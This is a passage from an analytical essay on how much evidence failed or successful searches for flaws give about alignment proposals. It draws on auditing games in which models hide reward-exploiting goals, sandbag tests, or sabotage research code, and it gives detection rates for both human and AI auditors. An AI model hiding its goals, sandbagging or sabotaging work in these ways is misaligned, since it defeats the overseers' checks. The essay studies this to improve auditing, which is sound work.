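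Steadily rising worry is not always a mistake. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river, with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, the boat will pass an all-clear sign after one mile. The risk of death is 8% now, with an 80% chance of rising to 10% when no sign appears and a 20% chance of falling to zero. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives a similar case, in which a long series of small increases in worry about AI is balanced by the small chance that someone will find a well-proven solution to alignment. In a reply to Carlsmith, Basil Halperin pointed to a debate in macroeconomics about charts on which financial markets seem to change their interest-rate forecasts predictably. He thinks rational updating can produce this pattern when the underlying trend shifts slowly.

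Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that people should usually expect to move further in the direction they already lean. Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning should expect the next piece of news to favour that candidate more often than not, perhaps raising the estimate to 63% two times in three and lowering it to 54% otherwise. So a reviewer who is 80% sure of a flaw can expect mostly upward steps. Carlsmith likewise thinks that people with a low estimate should generally expect to become less worried, and that a steady rise from a low estimate is a warning sign unless their situation resembles the boat's.

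But a prolific breaker can make each rise in worry likely even when the reviewer starts with little worry. Suppose a reviewer's worry begins at 10%, and ten breakers with the prolific breaker's rates search the same proposal independently. The first search has an 81.5% chance of raising the reviewer's worry. The chance that all ten do so is only about 16%, and the reviewer's worry should then be at 38%. If it keeps rising through nearly every series of ten reviews, the most likely explanation is that empty searches are not lowering it. Carlsmith once overheard a person worried about AI say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but "only a priori arguments for comfort". He grants that some dangers may give little warning. In that case the absence of warning signs is weak reassurance, but it must still be some reassurance if their presence would have been alarming.

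Worry that swings back and forth is also suspicious. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay considered someone who expects to go from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so the probability of all ten round trips is less than half a percent. Reviewers who move to 30% whenever the breaker speaks and return to 20% whenever the builder replies are probably reacting to whoever spoke last.

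One series of increases in a reviewer's estimate can't show whether the reviewer is reasoning badly, because a rational but unlucky reviewer could have the same history. Lewis recommends checking calibration over many questions, such as whether events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. However, reviewers seldom learn the outcomes. A reviewer who finds an inconsistency still has to work out which belief was wrong. Carlsmith warns against holding a new estimate down just to stay consistent with an old one, which may have been too low.

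### Writing down the expected outcome

Reviewers can catch most of these inconsistencies by writing down, before the search starts, their present belief, the probability of each kind of report, and the belief they would hold after each one. Suppose a reviewer at 50% expects a story with 85% probability, would go to 70% after one, and would go to 45% after an empty search. The weighted average is 66% rather than the 50% they started with, so at least one of the numbers has to change. The reviewer may already be more worried than they admitted, or may be planning to react too strongly to a story they expect.

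It is much harder to weigh both possible outcomes honestly after the breaker has produced a failure story. Nobody then has to say what an empty search would have meant, and the reviewer can easily imagine having been surprised by the story. Yudkowsky says scientists record their predictions in advance because people see only one of the outcomes.

Scott Alexander's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes a dispute of this kind. In an experiment, Anthropic's AI model Claude had resisted attempts to change its values. Critics complained that alignment researchers would have raised the alarm whatever happened, since an AI that resists can fight humans and one that doesn't is easily turned evil. Alexander answered with a 2015 wiki entry on corrigibility, an AI's tendency to let people change its values. It showed that researchers had considered resistance the bad outcome for almost a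 decade, which is good evidence that they didn't choose their interpretation after seeing the result. The entry doesn't show how much the opposite result would have reassured them. They could have shown that by writing down a number for each outcome.

A reviewer's written estimates can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. A reviewer who believes that the prolific breaker's false-alarm rate is 10% will expect a failure story for 52.5% of proposals and will raise their belief that a proposal is flawed to 90% after each story. These figures correctly average out to the reviewer's prior. But the breaker will deliver stories for 87.5% of proposals. After a few dozen reviews, a reviewer who had written down 52.5% would see that either flaws or false alarms must be much more common than they had assumed.

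## What a search that finds nothing shows

Reviewers can weigh an empty search with the same two rates they use for a story. A breaker finds nothing against a flawed proposal with probability 1 − hit rate, and nothing against a sound one with probability 1 − false-alarm rate, so

likelihood ratio of an empty search = (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For the selective breaker, with rates of 60% and 5%, the ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so reviewers who start at 50% should fall to 30%. For the prolific breaker, with rates of 95% and 80%, the ratio is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, so they should fall to 20%, as worked out earlier. An empty search by the prolific breaker is therefore stronger evidence than one by the selective breaker, even though a story from the prolific breaker is much weaker evidence.

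In the effort model, each attempt succeeds with probability *a* = 0.1 against a flawed proposal and *b* = 0.02 against a sound one. A search finds nothing when all *n* attempts fail, so the ratio is ((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))ⁿ, or (0.9/0.98)ⁿ. Reviewers in this table start at 50%, and the last column repeats the earlier ratios for a story.

| Attempts | Chance of an empty search, flawed | Chance of an empty search, sound | Ratio for an empty search | Probability of a flaw after it | Ratio for a story |
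|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 0.92 | 48% | 5 |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 0.43 | 30% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 0.014 | 1.4% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 1.15 |

A longer search gives a flaw more chances to turn up, so finding nothing is more surprising if the proposal is flawed. When a motivated breaker searches harder, a failure story becomes weaker evidence against the proposal and an empty search becomes stronger evidence for it. Lenient reviewers have a similar effect. If they let a further 10% of attempts pass, as in the earlier example, the ratio for a story from ten attempts drops from 3.6 to about 1.2, and the ratio for an empty search drops from 0.43 to 0.39.

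Hard searches rarely find nothing, though. After 100 attempts, the breaker would have an acceptable story about 87% of sound proposals, so only the other 13% would benefit from a search that found nothing.

The probabilities of a flaw in the bottom rows of the table are also far too low. A hundred failed attempts to find a flaw lower reviewers' estimate from 50% to 1 in 5,000 only because the model assumes every flaw has the same 10% chance of being found on each attempt.

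### Flaws the breaker cannot see

Real breakers have blind spots, kinds of flaw they would not find however long they searched. Suppose a share *u* of flawed proposals have a flaw of this kind. To the breaker, these proposals look just like sound ones, so each attempt against them succeeds with probability *b*. The chance of an empty search for a flawed proposal is then *u*(1 − *b*)ⁿ + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*)ⁿ. Dividing by (1 − *b*)ⁿ, the chance for a sound proposal, gives

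likelihood ratio = *u* + (1 − *u*) × ((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the search gets longer, but the first stays the same, so the ratio never falls below *u*. If the breaker cannot see 20% of flaws, an empty search of 10 attempts lowers reviewers' probability of a flaw from 50% to 35%, and one of 50 attempts lowers it to just over 17%. Another 50 failed attempts lower it by less than one percentage point, and it always stays above 0.2/1.2, or about 17%.

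This floor depends on the reviewers' initial belief. With the same blind spot, reviewers who begin at 90% can never get below 64%, while those who begin at 5% can get down to about 1%.

A small blind spot can matter more than everything else in the model. With *u* at 1%, the ratio after 100 attempts is about 0.01, fifty times the figure in the table. The breaker's own searches can't reveal how large *u* is, so to estimate it, someone else has to find flaws that this breaker missed.

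### Similar and different breakers

Hiring ten more breakers who have read the same papers and worked in the same groups mostly adds attempts, which barely lower the ratio once it is close to *u*. A breaker with different knowledge can reduce *u*. If two breakers each miss 20% of flaws, and what one misses is independent of what the other misses, only 4% of flaws escape both. For reviewers who start at a 50% probability that the proposal is flawed, the lowest probability they can reach after a failed search then falls from 17% to about 4%.

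Blind spots are unlikely to be completely unrelated. Software engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that if one version failed, the others would outvote it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that in experiments this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were harder to handle. When one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

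Some flaws in alignment proposals may also be harder to find than others. Suppose half of them are easy and no breaker misses them, while each breaker misses 40% of the hard half. Each breaker still misses 20% overall, but two breakers working separately both miss 8%, twice the 4% they would both miss if all flaws were equally hard to find. The floor is then about 7%, still less than half of what it was with one breaker. Evidence from software also suggests that diversity helps moderately. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that it clearly gives some improvement over a single version.

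AI breakers could help in the same way, because they may find flaws that people overlook. The AI scanning service mentioned earlier found five vulnerabilities in curl that the maintainers confirmed. That result doesn't show whether the flaws were in a human blind spot or people hadn't searched long enough. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so running a thousand of them may do more to increase *n* than to reduce *u*.

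### Who pays for the search

Reviewers have more reason to believe a breaker who reports finding nothing if that breaker is paid for each accepted failure story. Withholding a story would mean losing the fee.

A tester whom the builder pays for a clean result has the opposite incentive. Suppose the tester makes 50 attempts with the same *a* and *b*, and hides the result four times out of five when there is a failure story to report. The tester would then submit clean reports on 80% of flawed proposals and 87% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.92, about the same as for a single attempt by a breaker who hides nothing. But a failure story from the builder's own tester may be unusually strong evidence if the tester reports only those too serious to hide.

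Paying breakers to find failures doesn't guarantee that they try. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a breaker collected a fixed fee and never searched. A report that claims 50 attempts and no failures then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.24, which lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to only 20%. If reviewers were sure the breaker had searched, it would fall to 1.4%. Bounties avoid fixed fees, but people who see little chance of winning one may not search either. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence unless reviewers know how many people searched and for how long.

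A breaker may also find a flaw but gain more by staying quiet. The builder could offer more than the bounty for silence, or the breaker could save the flaw for a later contest with a larger prize. Even without an offer, a breaker who hopes for more work from the same company might hold back an embarrassing story. An empty report is credible only if a breaker who had found a flaw would have been better off reporting it, even counting all of these rewards for silence.

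An honest, hard-working breaker may find no failure story and still suspect a flaw. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Demski argues that people can have good reasons for a belief without being able to put them into words. Reviewers could therefore ask the breaker to estimate how likely the proposal is to be flawed, as well as asking for a story. But the estimate is easier to exaggerate than a story, because the breaker doesn't have to support it.

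### Random tests and directed searches

Testing a finished system on randomly chosen cases can put an upper limit on how often it fails, which a breaker's search cannot do. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of the cases it will meet in use, and testers draw *n* of those cases at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, or about 0.1% for 3,000 trials.

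A breaker's 3,000 failed attempts give no such limit, because the breaker chooses which cases to consider. This is often an advantage. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but someone who understands the design might find it in an afternoon. But a breaker who thinks only about exotic scenarios could miss a failure that affects 1% of ordinary cases, which 300 random tests would catch about 95% of the time.

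Random testing becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They show that an observer who starts with no view about a program's reliability, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give even odds that it will run for the same period again without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to see a billion hours of testing, which would take more than 100,000 years.

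Other evidence closes only part of the gap. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a development method that met its reliability target on all ten earlier projects has an 11/12 chance, or 92%, of doing so again, if engineers know nothing else about it. To be very confident after a feasible amount of testing, observers must have been nearly that confident before it began.

Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the procedure for recognising failures is right. These doubts have the same effect as a blind spot. If there is a 1% chance that the equipment would have recorded no failures whatever happened, the likelihood ratio can't fall below about 0.01, however many tests are run.

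The 3/*n* limit also holds only if the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use. In the vault example, a million clean trials on cases that people can check would limit the rate of wrong answers on similar cases, but they would not show whether training had produced the honest translator or the human simulator, whose answers differ only when a plan fools the camera. When a proposal exists only on paper, reviewers have nothing to run, so a directed search may be their only option.

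### Estimating what remains undiscovered

A search that finds no failures may still produce evidence of how thorough it was. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies this idea to fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if any make it crash. He borrows methods from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. If many species have turned up exactly once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen.

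The Good–Turing estimator, the simplest of these methods, estimates the probability that the next observation will be a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the sample size. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on German naval codes during the Second World War.

In fuzzing, a species can be a path that an input takes through the program's code. Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, for a week and found no crashes. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the next input had about a 1 in 140,000 chance of taking a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million. An input that reveals a new kind of crash also counts as a new species, so the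 chance that the next input reveals one is no higher than that.

A related formula uses the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice to estimate how many remain undiscovered. After 24 hours, the estimate was that the fuzzer had found 98% of the paths it could reach, with about 100 left. By the end of the week, it had found roughly 300 more.

The fuzzer may have beaten the estimate because it adapts, building new inputs from those that have already reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the risk when the search adapts like this, because the chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. An engineer who relies on them may stop testing far too early. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), Lee and Böhme tested an estimator adapted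 for such fuzzers on eight programs. It also understated the chance of reaching new code, on average by a factor of at least 100 on each program. Two alternative estimators overstated that chance, usually by a factor of more than ten.

Reviewers could try something similar with failure stories. Suppose ten breakers work separately, and each lists every way they can think of for training to go wrong, including ideas they couldn't turn into an acceptable story. If 20 ideas each appear on only one list, an eleventh breaker should add about two new ideas on average, compared with about 0.1 if only one idea does. If neither group finds an acceptable story, the first group's result is less reassuring, because its members are still coming up with new ideas.

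Ideas that always come together should count as one. Lee and Böhme describe an imaginary program in which a single input reaches more than a thousand pieces of new code. Counting each piece separately gives an impossible probability of about 10 that the next input will reach new code, while counting inputs gives 0.03. A breaker may likewise list a dozen failures that all depend on one unusual assumption.

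These estimates cover only what the same kind of searcher could eventually find. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only within the fuzzer's search space, meaning the inputs it can generate. Ten breakers with the same training might list the same ideas because there are no others, or because none of them knows the ideas that remain.

### An encryption scheme that stood for eleven years

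Cryptographers can seldom prove that a scheme is secure, so they often have to rely on searches that find no attack. According to Communications of the ACM, Dustin Moody of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says the best they can do is report that many smart people have looked for years and found no promising attack. SIDH, which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, passed this test for about a decade.

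Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) describes how SIDH lets two people agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Each person takes a secret walk through an enormous network of elliptic curves, mathematical objects already widely used in cryptography. Each publishes the endpoint and some extra information about the walk, then takes a second walk from the other person's endpoint. Both second walks end at the same place, which becomes the key. Cryptographers hoped that even a quantum computer could not reconstruct the secret walks.

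SIKE, a system built on SIDH, was an entry in NIST's competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Before the break, researchers knew of some limited attacks. In a conference talk, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed general-purpose attacks, an attack that worked only for unbalanced settings, and an attack on a version that reused keys. SIKE advanced to the competition's fourth round on 5 July 2022.

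On 30 July, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, showed how to recover the secret key from the extra information that the two people exchange. Their first program broke the lowest security level in about an hour and the highest in under a day. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a smaller version, and Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that Castryck and Decru's code did so in less than five minutes on a single processor core. NIST now notes that SIKE's developers consider it insecure.

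The break relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before anyone proposed SIDH. Decru was trying to extend the scheme for another purpose, and when that failed he realised his approach might work as an attack. He and Castryck then found Kani's theorem in the literature, and Castryck recalls that the attack took only a day or two from there. The attack moved from elliptic curves to more complicated objects called abelian surfaces, which surprised Jao. But in Queen's University's *Mathematics works in serendipitous ways*, Kani says his group had been using such objects to study elliptic curves since the 1980s.

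This looks very much like a shared blind spot. The same specialists might eventually have found the attack with more years of searching, but a mathematician from Kani's field who studied SIDH might have found it much sooner. Even so, having the right knowledge was not enough. Kristin Lauter had helped develop this branch of cryptography and had also worked on abelian surfaces, but she missed the attack. She told Quanta Magazine, "So shame on me for not thinking about it".

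The SIDH break also came with little warning. StatNano (2022) quotes the cryptographer Christopher Peikert saying that serious attacks usually come soon after a scheme appears, build up gradually, or only weaken the scheme. Attackers made "essentially no progress" on SIDH for 11 to 12 years, then broke it completely. An estimate based on the rate of new discoveries would have been reassuring until the break.

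One failure doesn't show how strong the evidence generally is when a decade of attacks finds no break. People tell the story of SIKE because someone broke it, and schemes that survive get less attention. To estimate *u*, researchers would need a list of all the schemes that survived ten years of serious attack, and a count of how many were broken later. Ward Beullens of IBM had already broken another entry in the same competition, Rainbow, in a weekend during the previous round. Peikert's remark about the usual pattern suggests that attacks in the early years do weed out many bad schemes. So the long search was probably evidence that SIDH was secure, though much weaker evidence than eleven years of effort might suggest.

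### Years of failing to find a failure story

Christiano hopes to put alignment methods through a similar test. In *My research methodology*, he says that at best he expects convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story", not a proof of safety. He compares his approach to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into precise definitions of security.

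Finding no failure story would be impressive, because under his strict standard breakers will probably find one even for a method that works in practice, and almost certainly for a flawed one. If capable breakers searched for years and found nothing, the main remaining worry would be their blind spots.

Those blind spots could matter more when builders revise their proposals in response to the breaker. In an earlier example, 100 out of 200 proposals were sound, 80 had flaws that the breaker always found and 20 had flaws that the breaker always missed. If builders abandon the 80, then 20 of the 120 survivors are flawed, or 17%. But in the builder-breaker game, builders revise a method after each story. Suppose half of the revisions fix the flaw and the other half only move it to where the breaker can't see it. All 200 proposals would then pass, and 60 of them, or 30%, would be flawed. Revision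 would make 40 more proposals sound, but a clean result would be weaker evidence of soundness than it would be for methods that nobody had adjusted to satisfy this breaker. A breaker who played no part in the revisions would provide a better test.

If a fully specified algorithm still has no failure story, Christiano would build it and see how it performs. He expects experiments to reveal failures that nobody anticipated or, more realistically, places where reality doesn't quite match the theory and there might be an undiscovered failure. He also thinks this practical work would eventually take far more effort than the theory.

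In the comments, he suggests that researchers who keep finding no failure story should next look for the reason and turn it into a general argument that none exists. A sound argument of that kind would cover flaws that no breaker had thought of and that the same people might never find by searching longer. It would still depend on its assumptions about the real system. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that a software proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong.

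## Measured success and false-alarm rates of paid searchers

The examples so far used invented hit rates and false-alarm rates. To measure real ones, someone has to know in advance which targets are flawed. AI researchers arrange this with auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other people, or AI agents, try to identify it. An auditor's job is similar to a breaker's, except that the auditor has a trained model to investigate and the breaker may have only a proposal on paper.

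If every model in a game has a planted flaw, the game can measure only the searchers' hit rate. Measuring their false-alarm rate requires models without a flaw, which few studies include.

### Hit rates in auditing games

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an early game in which human teams looked for a model's hidden goal. The researchers had trained the model to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The hidden goal produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. That is a 75% hit rate, but with only four teams the true rate could plausibly be 40% or 90%, and all four investigated the same flaw.

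Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played the same game. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. They found the goal in only 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. If runs failed independently, four runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time. Pooling many runs did no better, which suggests that the agents shared blind spots or that the pooled system didn't always recognise the right answer.

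A second Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours. It flagged many conversations as possibly concerning, and a person then had to review them and reject the false alarms.

Searching the training data had been one of the main ways to win the original game. For Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers took away access to that data and gave the auditor a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The auditor won 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it. The tool sometimes invents details, so the researchers look for recurring themes in its output and try to confirm them by other methods.

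Sheshadri and colleagues built a much broader benchmark of 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. All the models had further training not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent, investigates a model and then submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a second AI model to write varied prompts. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer agents may well do better.

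Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The best tool had a success rate of 86.6% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and been given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The average across all tools was 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and been given the stronger kind.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached 59% on the same benchmark with a small add-on that gets a model to describe behaviours it has learned. This is again only a hit rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. Nine wrong guesses also don't lower the agent's score if the tenth is right. The agent always has to submit ten guesses, so it would submit ten even about a model with no planted behaviour, and its false-alarm rate would be 100% if reviewers treated any guess as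 a finding.

A hit rate alone limits how reassuring an empty search can be, because the likelihood ratio for an empty search can't be lower than 1 minus the hit rate, whatever the false-alarm rate is. With a hit rate of 58%, the ratio is at least 0.42, so an auditor who finds nothing can lower reviewers' belief in a flaw from 50% to about 30% at best. With a hit rate of 13%, the belief can fall only to about 47%. Reviewers also need the false-alarm rate to know how much a finding should raise their belief.

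### Games that include sound models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during tests. Two of the three benign models had harmless odd habits that the red team had added to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-reasoning. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 in which they could train them.

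In the first phase, the blue team put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models. They cleared Cedar, a sandbagger that imitated a weaker model, and wrote that it was "the only model that should be deployed". They flagged the other sandbagger, Oak, but were most confident, at 92%, that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, where it was not. They gave 75% for hacking challenges, the only tasks on which it was sandbagging. Oak would still count as a success if we counted only verdicts.

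Training access helped with some models. Cedar's scores rose sharply after it was trained on a single correct demonstration, and the team caught it. The team also cleared one of the three benign models, but it still suspected the other two and no longer flagged Oak.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic game with much better results. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but had not been trained to evade an audit. The other two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge the models. The auditor classified all five correctly. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost among the transcripts.

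With so few models, some raw rates are 0% or 100%, which would make some likelihood ratios zero or infinite. The ratios below are therefore calculated with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added to each count. The same rule gave a development method with ten successes in ten projects an 11/12 chance of succeeding again.

| Search | Flawed models flagged | Sound models flagged | Ratio for a finding | Ratio for an empty search |
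|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, no training access | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Sandbagging, with training access | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Overt sabotage, human and agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3.2 | 0.27 |
| Overt sabotage, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The first row is weak evidence. Taken literally, it means that an accusation from the blue team should make reviewers slightly less suspicious of a model, but someone who tossed a coin for each of the five models would do that badly or worse about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say that five models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. The third row is also weak evidence, since someone who picked three of the five models at random would have a one in ten chance of picking the three saboteurs. Reviewers who accept the third row's ratios and start out 50% confident that a model is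 a saboteur should move to 76% after an accusation and 21% after a clean report.

The sabotage auditor got the better result in two hours, while the sandbagging team spent 240 person-hours, so more effort doesn't explain the difference. The sandbagging models were built to escape detection, and the benign models were built to look like they were sandbagging. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on the sound cases as well as the searcher. A breaker who rarely raises false alarms about conventional alignment proposals might raise many about a sound proposal with strange features.

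Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on on the same two sandbagging models. It described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models with other planted behaviours. A single response therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 if it mentions sandbagging and 0.8 if it doesn't. The comparison models all had flaws of their own, so 15.8% is the rate at which the add-on wrongly reported sandbagging in flawed models, not a false-alarm rate for sound ones. Many of the behaviours it reported for the original model, which had no planted behaviour, were invented and resembled its training examples.

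Some studies combine the two rates in one figure. A third Anthropic agent, which builds a test for a behaviour that researchers specify, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, a blue team receives two nearly identical models and must identify the one trained on harmful data. One family of methods was always right, but the models were small and the red team had given hints. Because exactly one model in each pair is flawed, every mistake is both a miss and a false alarm. Reviewers of a real proposal have no guarantee that there is a flaw to find, and they seldom have a nearly identical, sound proposal for comparison.

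### AI reviewers of research

AI systems now also review research, including the work of other AI systems. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* tested whether auditors could detect sabotage in the code behind machine-learning papers. The best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it would give a sabotaged project a higher suspicion score than an honest one 77% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. Human auditors, who had two hours and the results of an AI audit, scored 0.68.

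AUROC summarises every possible trade-off between hits and false alarms, so calculating a likelihood ratio also requires a cutoff. If the suspicion scores for sabotaged and honest projects follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.77 means the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. That happens to be the gap in the earlier example of a breaker who submits the best of twenty stories.

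| Auditor and cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio for a finding | Ratio for an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI, cutoff midway | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| Best AI, strict cutoff | 27% | 5% | 5.5 | 0.76 |
| Human with AI help, cutoff midway | 63% | 37% | 1.7 | 0.59 |

The strict cutoff more than doubles the weight of a finding, but the auditor then misses nearly three-quarters of the sabotage, so an empty search is less reassuring. Reviewers who start at 50% would still have considerable doubt after applying any of these ratios, since even the 5.5 takes them only to about 85%.

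Detecting a problem is also easier than locating it. The best auditor located the sabotage with its first guess 42% of the time and within its first five guesses 53% of the time. These auditors had the code and could run experiments on it, which reviewers of an untested training method cannot do.

An AI reviewer may also repeat someone else's mistake. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) studied an AI auditor that reviews the work of a chain of AI agents and decides whether one of them is to blame for a defect. The auditor's instructions were neutral and stated that reporting no defect could be the right answer. It almost never blamed an agent unless one of them had already raised an alarm. It blamed someone 62.6% of the time when an agent had raised a false alarm about sound work, but only 40.4% of the time when there was a real defect.

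The auditor's overall false-alarm rate depends on how often agents raise false alarms. If they raise them for 10% of sound work, the auditor will blame someone in only about 6% of sound cases, and an accusation has a likelihood ratio of about 6.5. If they raise them for all sound work, the ratio is about 0.65. Reviewers who ask an AI system to check a breaker's story are closer to the second case, because the story is an alarm. The auditor's agreement would then add little to the breaker's story.

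Researchers are starting to measure both rates on a larger scale. *AutoMonitor-Bench*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, reports a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each of 22 language models acting as monitors. Its 3,010 test samples include examples of AI misbehaviour and harmless counterparts to them. Performance varied substantially between models, so reviewers can't assume that rates measured for one AI critic apply to another.

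### The curl bounty

Auditors in these games have little to gain from a false accusation. People who report software flaws for money have the same incentive as a paid breaker. In October 2024, more than five years after the curl project began its bounty, *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) put the share of reports that were "not even a bug" at 65.3%. The other 34.7% included ordinary bugs as well as security vulnerabilities. Some reporters had run automatic scanners on the code or the project's website and insisted that the results deserved a reward.

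The 65.3% figure is the share of reports that were wrong, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases that lead to a report. How much the two differ depends on the base rate, which is how common flaws are among the things people examine.

Suppose the selective breaker from earlier, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, examines 1,000 pieces of code, of which 10 are flawed. The breaker reports 6 of the flawed pieces and about 50 of the 990 sound ones, so only 11% of the reports are valid. Now suppose the prolific breaker, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 80%, examines 1,000 pieces, of which 950 are flawed. This breaker reports about 902 of the flawed pieces and 40 of the 50 sound ones, so 96% of the reports are valid despite the much higher false-alarm rate.

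The same arithmetic applies to the 15–16% of reports that curl's maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities in 2026. A report had a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 if one in ten of the suspicions people investigated was a real vulnerability, and about 18 if one in a hundred was. Nobody knows which is closer, because people who look at curl's code and find nothing wrong don't file a report. The hit rate is also unknown, since nobody can count the vulnerabilities everyone has missed.

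But a maintainer with a queue of reports to read cares about the share that are valid. When curl closed its bounty, a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, also complained in a blog post quoted by LWN about reporters who "try too hard to twist whatever they find into something horribly bad". Some argued for their findings at great length. Reviewers of failure stories could face the same pressure, and it would be harder to resist if they had no code to point to.

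According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, so AI was not the whole problem. The project kept accepting reports without paying for them, and CoClaw, an unsigned website, says the project returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in February. The faster flow of mostly AI-assisted reports described earlier came after the bounties ended. Reputation, curiosity or cheap AI tools can evidently keep people searching without a bounty, so reviewers shouldn't assume that an unpaid breaker made only a few attempts.

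The confirmed share after the bounty can't be compared directly with the 34.7% from 2024, because the earlier figure includes ordinary bugs. A lower share after the bounty would not show that reports had become worse.

### Audits without an answer key

Curl's maintainers can usually settle a dispute by reading the code and running it. Auditors of real AI models can also run the model, but they may still disagree about whether they have found a flaw. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated settings that gave them a reason to sabotage the work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulations. Many of these cases came from overeagerness, where the model took a role too far or pursued a goal too hard.

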